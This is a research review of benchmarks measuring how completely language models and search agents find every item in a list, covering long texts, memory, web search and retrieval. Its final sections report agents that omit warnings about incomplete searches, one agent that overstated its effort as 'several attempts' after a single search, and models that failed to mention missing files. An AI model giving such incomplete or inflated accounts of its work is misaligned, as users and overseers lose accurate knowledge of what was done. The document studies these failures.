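IFScale, a benchmark from 2025, tests only whether a model can cover a long list, without having to search a text for the items. It gives the model a list of exact words, such as "customer" and "revenue", and asks for a business report that includes them all. A program then counts how many appear. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a May 2026 rerun in which three models from 2025 began to drop words when the list passed 100 and dropped up to half of them at 500, much as in the original study.

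Newer models included all 500 required words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words on a 5,000-word list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began omitting words at around 750 and omitted nearly half at 2,000.

Arize describes this as roughly a tenfold improvement in a year, from a ceiling of 200 to 300 words to one near 2,000. That is fair for the best models, but DeepSeek's improvement was closer to threefold. Arize sells tools for building and monitoring AI agents, and it made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5, including trial runs, so there is reason for some caution about the exact figures. The large increase is still hard to dismiss, because the older models failed at lengths the newer ones handled perfectly.

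A model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still misses about 50. At the highest counts, some models also missed words because they didn't finish the report. GPT-5.5 sometimes ended partway with an apology about "practical response limits", and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. The prompt gives every required word in a numbered list, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model would recognize matches on its own.

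### Inconsistencies in professional documents

*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) presents FIND, a benchmark that mostly tests whether models can recognize matches. It is built from company filings, bond documents, employment statistics and non-fiction books. Financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each of 375 documents, for instance by making a total differ from the sum of its rows. Half the documents had more than 35,000 tokens. The model had to list every inconsistency it could find, and it succeeded if the list included the inserted one.

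GPT-5 found 64% of the inserted inconsistencies and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61%, the best results of 11 models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 found 87% in the employment reports, which averaged 10,000 tokens, but only 43% in bond disclosures, which averaged 123,000. Recall for both models fell by about 2.6 percentage points for every extra 10,000 tokens, after adjusting for the type of document and inconsistency. Longer documents may differ in other ways, so length is not necessarily the cause. The output limit almost certainly didn't cause the drop, since the models seldom came near it.

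Structural inconsistencies, such as references to the wrong table and missing information, were the hardest to find. GPT-5 found 54% of them, compared with 68% of the numerical ones. No model found the inserted inconsistency in 78 of the documents.

Models did worse on inconsistencies that nobody had planted. Analysts had found real ones in 45 financial reports, mostly in the sums of long tables, and the best models found only 7% to 11% of them. GPT-5 found the inconsistency in 12 of 25 research papers whose authors had later corrected one. The planted inconsistencies may have been easier to find, as planted items can be, but long sums are also unusually laborious to check.

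GPT-5 also reported many problems that the experts had not inserted, and on average graders accepted 52.5% of its suggestions as real. The financial experts at first agreed on only 59% of these suggestions, so it would be hard to make a complete reference list for such documents. About three-quarters of the model's suggestions were in the first half of a document. If this reflects a bias towards early text, FIND overstates recall somewhat, because the inserted inconsistencies were on average only 30% of the way through.

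### Why each further match is harder

Yu and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest of their five models, to see how a model gathers several matches. The model had to name three keys with the same value. Just before it wrote the first key, a probe could identify that key's first digit but could not detect the second or third key. The model was evidently retrieving the keys one at a time as it wrote. It also attended less to the second key when writing it than it had to the first, and less still to the third.

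The researchers also gave larger models all the matching keys except one and asked for the remaining one. With 100 pairs, GPT-4o found it every time when there were three matches, 92% of the time when there were ten, and 42% when there were 30. With 1,000 pairs and 100 matches, it succeeded 1% of the time. Errors compounding across matches can't explain this decline, because the model had only one key left to find.

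The researchers suspect that a model has to rule out every match it has already named, so to find the tenth match it must search the text and also exclude the first nine. The test shows that the search gets harder, but it doesn't establish that ruling out earlier matches is the reason.

A matching key that is not yet on the list is a kind of gap, and there is independent evidence that models are bad at noticing gaps. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models two copies of a text, one with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and records of code changes, and the two copies together averaged only 5,000 tokens.

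Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average F1 of 71.2, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6, both in reasoning mode. GPT-4o scored 42.0. No model scored above 40 on the code changes. Inserted lines were far easier to find than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted sentences about Harry Potter into poems at the same rate, three models identified them with an F1 of about 99.5, but the same models scored between 30 and 74 on missing lines of poetry.

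Fu and colleagues suggest that attention has nothing to match because a deleted line leaves no token behind. Marking the place of each deleted line raised scores by an average of 35.7%, which fits this explanation. But the markers also help in another way, because the model can go straight to each gap and copy the line that belongs there.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. When several lines in a row are missing, a model that finds the first can keep copying until the two versions agree again, but it must find each isolated gap separately. A list missing only three of its 100 items could therefore be harder for a model to repair than one that breaks off in the middle. Reasoning mode raised Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, but used about 8,000 extra tokens per text.

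Models also struggle to find a single match when the condition takes some calculation, so exclusion and gaps can't explain every failure. When GPT-4o was asked for the one student whose grade average fell within a given range, it was right 92% of the time with ten students and 30% with 100. Attention can compare a query with all the earlier tokens at once, which works well when the model is looking for an identical value. Checking whether numbers fall between two limits seems to require a separate step for each number. Since a model does only a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, it may have to write those steps out.

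### The effect of length itself

A model may fail even after it has found the relevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the information needed to solve a problem at the start of a prompt and the question at the end, with unrelated essays in between. At 30,000 tokens, the small model Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, no fewer than it could without the essays, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

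The essays may have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank space, and accuracy still fell. They then blocked the model from attending to the filler, so the only remaining difference was the greater distance between the information and the question. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still dropped from 97% to 47% at 30,000 tokens.

Commercial models lost less accuracy in the blank-space test. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors on the addition task at any length, and Gemini's accuracy at school mathematics improved. The table shows a fall of 67.6 points for Claude on multiple-choice questions, but it also lists identical scores for Claude on addition and coding, which looks like a copying error. The researchers did not measure how well the commercial models could recite the information, because they sometimes refused. The finding that length lowers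 accuracy despite perfect retrieval is therefore based on two small open models.

None of these problems required a list, but a model that judges less accurately in a long text will reject some true matches when making one, even if it could quote them on request.

Having the model recite the relevant passages, then answer from those alone in a new prompt, partly solves the problem. This raised the accuracy of another small model, Mistral-7B, from 35.5% to 66.7% on school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler. To produce a complete list, however, the model still has to find every relevant passage before it can recite them, which is the hard part. Asking about one short piece of the text at a time avoids that difficulty, as long as no match depends on facts in different pieces.

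### Checking items one at a time

If a search needs a step for every item, a prompt can ask for those steps. Yu and colleagues compared four prompts on GPT-4o, using lists of 100 items:

| Instruction | 20 matching keys | 10 matching students | One key in a range | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 50% | 0% | 38% | 12 |
| Think step by step, but don't check each item | 52% | 10% | 47% | 340 |
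| Judge every item in turn | 90% | 20% | 100% | 1,500 |
| Judge every item and keep a running list | 92% | 90% | 100% | 1,700 |

The token counts are for the tasks as a group. Twelve tokens is too short for a list of ten names, so the first figure mainly reflects questions with one answer.

The second prompt is a poor test of ordinary step-by-step reasoning because it forbids the steps that would help. Its results do show that writing more is not enough, since 340 tokens of general reasoning barely improved the lists of keys.

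Judging each item was enough for the keys but not for the students. A model that has written "yes" beside ten names scattered among 100 still has to find those ten in its own text, which is the same problem it started with. The running list removes this second search because the model adds each match as soon as it finds it, so the final version of the list is already complete.

If the model reprints the list after every addition, it writes $1+2+\dots+10=55$ entries for ten matches, but 5,050 for 100. Having a program collect every item marked "yes" would require less writing from the model and guarantee that no marked item gets lost at the end.

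Reasoning mode now produces many of these steps without a special prompt. In Jain and Velingker's alphabetical task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97% with high reasoning and 25% with none. Some open models, whose reasoning users can read, copied out large stretches of the word list as they reasoned, which sometimes used up the output limit before they reached an answer.

A model also has more chances to make mistakes on a longer list. *RecaLLM* (2026) found that models retrieved facts from their input less accurately after reasoning than when they answered immediately, mostly because they copied the facts incorrectly. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ sometimes forgot or misread its input when it had to look things up repeatedly. It therefore seems better to send 1,000 items in batches of, say, 50 than to ask for 1,000 judgments in one answer.

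### Where search programs help and where they fail

For structured data, a search program is more reliable than a model and uses less computation. Finding every key with the value 0 takes a line or two of code, which checks the thousandth pair the same way as the first. Yu and colleagues recommend this approach and give an example in which GPT-4o wrote a correct Python program for a search it had failed when answering directly. The same approach would solve AbsenceBench, since standard file-comparison tools list every deleted line.

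A program can still leave a list incomplete if its rule is wrong. The example program stops at the first match, which is right for a question with one answer. Someone who reused it to find all the matches would get only one, with no error message.

The rule also has to cover every form a match can take. A search for "June" would miss a contract that ends "three months after 15 March", and no search pattern reliably finds matches for a condition such as "contradicts the passage beside it".

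Missed matches limit some of the newest agents, which are models that can run code and search files on their own. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested three of them on finding every matching document in ten collections from law, medicine, programming and fact-checking. The full collections had between 4,676 and 290,956 documents, and about one document in 20 was a match. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Opus 5.5 worked in Anthropic's Claude Code. All three had high reasoning settings and no internet access.

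One task was to find every statement that contradicted the passage paired with it. GPT-6.1 Sol printed 295 of the 290,956 documents and wrote rules to detect negations, numbers, actions and dates. It refined the rules over several rounds, but about 99% of the documents never appeared in its context. It returned 2,057 correct documents, a recall of 17.7%.

In another task, the agents had to find faulty computer programs. GPT-6.1 Sol ran the programs on the sample inputs that came with each problem. This was a sensible check, but 221 of the 305 faulty programs passed it, and GPT-6.1 Sol missed 197 of those. When GPT-6 Astra looked for false claims, it skipped any whose words all appeared in the evidence. One of the claims it skipped was false because it swapped two reviewers' ratings.

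The agents built on OpenAI's models found a smaller share of the matches as the collections grew. With a tenth of each collection, average recall was 80% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 84% for GPT-6 Astra. With the full collections, it fell to 48% and 53%. Claude Opus 5.5, which read far more of the text, fell only from 84% to 81%.

### The cost of reading everything

Claude Opus 5.5 usually divided the documents among dozens of copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers compared it with a simple program that had a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, read every document. On random halves of the collections, the average results were:

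| System | Recall | Precision | Tokens used, relative to the collection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.06 | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | 0.08 | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | 2.56 | $317 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | 1.61 | $29 |

GPT-6 Luna found almost as many matches as Opus 5.5 for less than a tenth of the price, but more than half of what it returned was wrong. Zhang, Roth and Wolfson propose having a stronger model check only the documents Luna selects. This seems the best plan for a user who needs high recall, because the more expensive model reads only a small share of the collection. But the stronger model can't recover the fifth of the matches that Luna rejected.

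Reading everything didn't guarantee good decisions either. On the contradiction task, the smaller models labeled 5,161 documents "uncertain". Opus 5.5 looked at 30 of them and then accepted all 5,161, which helped raise recall to 79.7% but also lower precision to 54.9%. When it searched for medical papers about particular side effects, it missed 232 matches. Of these, 196 had passed its first keyword screen, but the smaller model, which saw only excerpts, had rated them too low.

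The researchers also tested the agents on sets of 100 documents, half of them matches, where F1 scores were 93% to 94%. They conclude that searching a large collection is much harder than judging single documents. But part of the difference arises because F1 falls when matches are rarer, even if the agent judges each document just as well. An agent that accepts 94% of true matches and 6% of other documents has an F1 of 94% if half the documents match. If only one in 20 does, its precision falls to 45% and its F1 to 61%. The fall in recall as the collections grew is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, because recall doesn't depend on how rare the matches are.

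In 184 of 200 runs, the final message from agents built on OpenAI's models did not mention that the search had been incomplete, even though the agents had processed less than a tenth as many tokens as the collections contained. Claude Opus 5.5 found more of the matches, and 72 of its 100 runs included a warning that the results might be incomplete.

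## How complete are lists drawn from memory, search or retrieval?

Requests for a list often come without a text to search. The model then has to recall items from its training, search the web, or rely on another program to pick out the relevant text, and it can miss items in different ways in each case.

### Partial recall from memory

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 1,094 questions to which published sources give two different answers. For example, some sources put Mother Teresa's birth on 26 August 1910 and others on 27 August. The researchers gave the models no search tools and told them to state every value they remembered, in at most three sentences, which is ample room for two dates.

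To find such disagreements, the researchers had a language model compare web pages that a quality filter had rejected, since these pages contain many rarely repeated facts. A search agent then looked for independent support for both answers, and people reviewed the results. Recall counts as complete if a response gives both answers and no wrong one, and as partial if it gives only one of them and nothing wrong. Every other response counts as failed. These are the percentages for ten of the models:

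| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4 | 45.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4 | 47.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0 | 52.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2 | 50.5 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.8 | 56.1 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3 | 59.2 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0 | 64.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 46.3 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7 | 17.0 | 81.4 |

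The three strongest models gave only one of the two answers on almost half of the questions and neither on fewer than 3%. They would have scored near 97% on a test that accepted either answer.

Larger models did much better, but mostly by turning failures into partial answers. From the smallest Qwen3.5 model to the largest, failures fell by 73 percentage points, while partial answers rose by 42 and complete answers by 31.

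Reasoning mode raised complete recall by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 for gpt-oss-120b, but by less than five for the Qwen3.5 models with nine billion parameters or more. It slightly lowered complete recall for the two smallest Qwen models. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B gave both reported dates for Marilyn Monroe's death, 4 and 5 August 1962. With reasoning, it gave only 5 August and added that "no reputable sources report a conflicting calendar date".

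Pan and colleagues also counted how many pages in a public training corpus supported each answer. Models gave both answers more often when the less common one had more support, with complete recall rising 15 points for each standard deviation of added support. More support for the common answer was associated with fewer failures and more partial answers. These are correlations, and the corpus is only a stand-in for each model's training data. They suggest that models often omit the less common answer because they barely learned it. But the gain from reasoning shows that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned some of the answers it left out without reasoning.

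Asking several models makes a complete answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. If a user could pick the best of the 32 responses to each question, 81.2% of the questions would have a complete answer. For the other 206 questions, no response had both answers. Merging partial responses might complete some of these, but not when the models all omit the same answer. When asked for the price of the Freedom 251, an Indian smartphone, 24 models gave partial answers, nearly all of them about $4. None of the 32 gave both $4 and the other reported price, $7.

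The study is weaker evidence about ordinary lists than its size suggests. Its 1,094 questions cover only 402 disagreements, because the researchers asked about many of the disagreements in more than one wording. A partial answer can also be better than a complete one. For Mother Teresa's date of birth, a model that gives only 26 August is arguably right, because 27 August is the date of her baptism. Sources don't disagree about an ordinary list such as the months with 31 days, so a model has no such reason to leave an item out.

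### Two tests of exhaustive web search

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from ByteDance, tests whether agents can find every item for a list by searching the web. It has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and each asks for a table. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025 with its date, tour, country, city and venue, which takes 533 rows.

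The researchers discarded any question that a model could answer from memory or that a person could finish in under ten minutes. In a sample of 100 tasks, people needed an average of 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per task. The reference tables average 939 cells for the English tasks and 2,001 for the Chinese ones.

The strictest score, the success rate, is the share of tables that match the reference table exactly. Row F1 gives credit for each fully correct row, and item F1 for each correct cell. The first results included these:

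| System | Success rate | Item F1 | Searches per task | Pages opened per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.4% | 41.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, reasoning | 2.6% | 48.3 | 22.1 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% | 57.9 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 4.5% | 52.6 | 13.3 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents | 3.6% | 62.2 | 27.6 | 11.6 |
| OpenAI o3, several agents | 5.1% | 57.3 | 26.7 | 16.3 |
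| One person | 20.0% | 82.4 | – | – |

The best success rate was about 5%. The later conference version, *WideSearch* (Wong, 2026), reports it as 7%. The human figures come from ten people who each did two tasks alone, using any tools they liked, so 20% means four of the 20 tables.

A success rate this low is a poor measure of how much is missing, because even tiny error rates add up over hundreds of cells. Precision and recall are more informative. When o3 ran with several agents, 67% of the cells it returned were correct, but it found only 55% of the cells in the reference tables. Every system in the study had lower recall than precision, so omissions were a bigger problem than wrong entries.

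Newer models do far better. OpenRouter (2026), which sells access to many models, reports in a comparison dated 11 August 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol reached an item F1 of 84.0% with up to 25 rounds of searching. That is slightly above the score for people working alone, although the human score covers only 20 tasks.

A list can have a high item F1 and still contain many faulty rows. In *Ko-WideSearch*, a similar benchmark in Korean, one result had an item F1 of 92.8 but a row F1 of 53.7. The agents usually found the right entries but got a value in the row wrong, most often in free-text cells. A missing row and a misspelled venue both lower row F1, though the missing row matters much more to someone who needs every concert. Separate figures for missing rows and wrong cells would be more useful.

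*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, has 900 questions in 17 fields. The answers are shorter but take more steps to find. For one question, a model must list every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the reference answer, and the team removed questions that proved ambiguous.

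A judge model compares each answer with the reference list and puts it in one of four classes. It is fully correct if it matches the list exactly, and fully incorrect if it contains nothing from the list. If it contains the whole list plus something wrong, it is "correct with extraneous answers". Any other answer is partially correct. Gupta and colleagues do not tabulate this class, but it must account for the remainder:

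| System | Fully correct | Incomplete (the remainder) | Complete, with extra items | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.6% | 20.8% | 9.9% | 12.8% | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 20.1% | 66.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 21.2% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 40.2 |

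The Gemini agent left items out of a list only a little more often than it added extra items to a complete one. Weaker systems lost most of their points on questions where they found no correct answers. The table understates how common omissions are on questions with several answers, because it also includes questions with a single answer, where a list can't be incomplete.

By mid-August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 77.0% accuracy on this benchmark with up to 25 rounds of searching. If accuracy here means the fully correct rate, that is 11 points above the best initial result and far above Claude Opus 4.5's 24%. Part of the improvement may come from a better search tool.

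### How a search agent decides to stop

A search ends when the model writes its final answer instead of calling a tool again. Wong and colleagues' prompt told the agents to keep using the tools "until all necessary data is obtained", but the models had to judge when that was. A search engine does not indicate when there is nothing more to find. Gupta and colleagues describe the difficulty as telling "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist".

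The software can also stop the model after a set number of rounds. OpenRouter, for example, ran its tests with limits of one, five and 25 rounds. Stops caused by a round limit or an output limit are easy to detect, unlike cases where the model stops early on its own.

When an item is missing, the agent's log can show whether it stopped too early, searched in the wrong way, or found the item and then dropped it. Wong and colleagues describe an agent that stopped too early when asked to list the annual growth of every sub-Saharan African economy from 2022 to 2024. It ran one broad search and opened one World Bank page, which had figures only for the region as a whole. It then stopped, although it could have searched for each country separately.

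The early agents generally seem to have stopped too soon. Those working alone opened between one and six pages per task, while people used 44. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since search results come with summaries and people opened extra pages to double-check, but it is hard to explain such a wide gap any other way.

More searching doesn't help if the agent looks for the wrong things. In another of Wong and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find the top five universities in each of five subject areas, along with their application deadlines and fees. All six of its searches were about the rankings, not the deadlines or fees. Doubao-Seed-1.6 ran more than twice as many searches as Claude Sonnet 4 but filled fewer cells correctly. *Ko-WideSearch* likewise reports that neither more searching nor more spending closed the gap between cell and row scores.

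Dividing the work among several agents raised item F1 for all seven models that Wong and colleagues tested this way. A lead agent splits the request and gives each part to another agent, which has a shorter list to complete. With this approach, *WideSeek-R1* (2026) reached an item F1 of 40.0% using a model with four billion parameters, about the same as the much larger DeepSeek-R1 working alone. Its score rose with more agents. However, if the lead agent leaves out part of the request, no agent will search for it.

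The best evidence for items lost during the write-up comes from *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers staged an attack on a computer network and asked eight models to list the attacker's steps from the logs. The extracted evidence was short enough to give each model in full. During one five-minute period, the attacker took 11 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 listed all of them, GPT-4o listed five and GPT-5-mini listed only two. Every step the models listed was real.

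The wording of the request also affected recall. Cadet and colleagues first asked for a narrative. When they asked instead for each step as a separate entry with its time, the recall of Claude and DeepSeek over the whole attack rose to 96%. The evidence hadn't changed, so the narratives must have left out steps that the models could identify. Item-by-item checking brings the same benefit when a model searches a long text.

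An error in the write-up can also make a list too long. One DeepSearchQA task is to list the botanists with papers in an Oxford collection who never held a certain professorship. GPT-5 Pro found the full list of botanists but did not remove those who had held the post. Gupta and colleagues class this as a failure to stop at the right point, but it looks more like a failure to apply the condition, since the model had already found the list it needed to filter.

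Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a final score cannot separate these causes, because it does not show how the agent reached its answer. They also report that the Gemini agent's fully correct rate rose from 67% with one attempt to 86% with eight. They probably counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. If so, the agent could find most of the lists but not reliably, and a user without the reference list would have to guess which attempt to trust.

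The safest stopping rule is to continue until the list reaches a total known from outside the search. For example, an agent that looks up admission requirements for the eight Ivy League universities can continue until it has eight rows. When nobody knows the total, the overlap between two independent searches can be used to estimate a rough minimum.

### Matches that never reach the model

In many products, a program called a retriever searches instead of the model. It ranks pieces of text by how well they fit the request and passes only the highest-ranked ones to the model.

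Cadet and colleagues' system works this way on security logs. Fixed queries first search the logs and summarize what they find, for instance as a ranked list of the outside addresses that a computer contacted. The retriever then selects the seven summaries closest to the question, and the model answers from those. The researchers tested the system on 17 malware incidents with almost 95,000 log entries in total, and they traced several omissions to limits in the software:

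- **Results per field.** The database returned only the ten most frequent values in each field. One attacker used 11 addresses, and the last never reached the model.
- **Length of the prompt.** A limit of 20,000 characters cut off much of the evidence on the largest incident, which involved three infected computers. Raising it to 60,000 characters raised recall on that incident from 27% to 98%.
- **Number of summaries.** With three summaries per question instead of seven, Claude Sonnet 4's recall on another incident was 50% instead of 100%.
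- **Length of the answer.** An output limit of 2,000 tokens cut off some answers. Doubling it solved the problem.

The limit of ten is the most troubling of these because ten addresses look like a complete list. The text contains no sign that there was an eleventh, and a stronger model would have missed it too.

Removing the limits does not solve the problem either. When the researchers gave Claude the raw logs of one incident, only 158 of the 3,694 entries fit, most of them records of the computer starting up, and recall was 50% instead of 100%. Extra summaries also stopped helping after a point. When the number of summaries rose from seven to 14, Claude's average recall stayed at 94% and GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 64%.

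A retriever can also leave out tools an agent needs. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that makes a payment. When hundreds of tools are available, many systems show the agent only those that seem relevant to the request. In *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, Zhang (2026) measured how often the selection contained every tool a request needed. One of the two test sets, AppWorld, has 456 tools and 345 requests about everyday apps. The typical request needs six of those tools.

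When the retrievers could select up to 16 tools, these were the results for four methods on AppWorld:

| Method | Needed tools found | Requests with every needed tool |
|---|---|---|
| Compare meanings of request and tool descriptions | 19.0% | 2.0% |
| Split the request with a language model, then compare | 41.7% | 3.5% |
| AnyTool, in which a language model browses the catalog | 75.7% | 30.1% |
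| COLT, trained on example requests | 70.2% | 32.8% |

Splitting the request more than doubled recall but hardly increased the number of complete sets. Of the two better methods, COLT needs example requests with known answers for the same catalog, and AnyTool needs about 31 calls to a language model and five minutes per request.

COLT and AnyTool also fail differently. Of the tools that COLT missed, 58% ranked between 17th and 50th, just below the cutoff, and on the second test set, MCP-Bench, 90% did. A longer selection, or a second program that re-ranks the top 50, could recover many of them. AnyTool fails mainly by stopping early. It usually found the tool that the request named but not the tools that supply that tool's inputs. For example, if asked to pay a friend, such a system might find the payment tool but miss the one that looks up the friend's account.

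Zhang then ran an agent on 60 of the AppWorld tasks with the tools that COLT had selected. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the selection was complete and on two of the 39 for which it wasn't. When Zhang supplied exactly the right tools, the agent succeeded on 26 of the same 39, so most of the failures were due to missing tools rather than to the difficulty of the tasks.

For catalogs of this size, the simplest remedy may be to skip the retriever. All the AppWorld tools take about 65,000 tokens, which fits in the context window of the model Zhang used. But the system would have to process those tokens every time it called the model, and the model would still have to choose among 456 tools.

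### Whether the user learns that a list is partial

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles they ran into, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to its coding agent Codex substantially reduced these omissions. If an instruction is enough to make a model mention a missing file, the model was able to detect the problem, and its failure to report it was at least partly default behavior.

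In the first DeepSearchQA results, GPT-5 Pro was asked about the punctuality of American airports and found a spreadsheet that apparently held all the data. It told the user that it could not open Excel files and stopped. The Gemini agent had the same problem but continued with other sources and gave a partially correct answer. A user might prefer either response, but the benchmark marks an answer with no correct items as fully incorrect, whether it explains the problem or invents a list. Training a model on such a score would therefore not teach it to report what it could not find.

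Reports of this kind can also mislead. The agent that gave up on the African growth figures told the user that it had failed "after several attempts", although its log shows one search and one page. It did lack a complete table, but a reader would conclude that the figures were hard to find. A list of the agent's searches, copied from the log by the software, would be more reliable than the model's own account.

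A model can report a missing file because it receives an error message, but it receives none when a database returns only 10 of 11 addresses. The software has to provide that warning. A database or retriever that shortens its results could include the number of results it left out, and the model could then request the rest or tell the user how many are missing.
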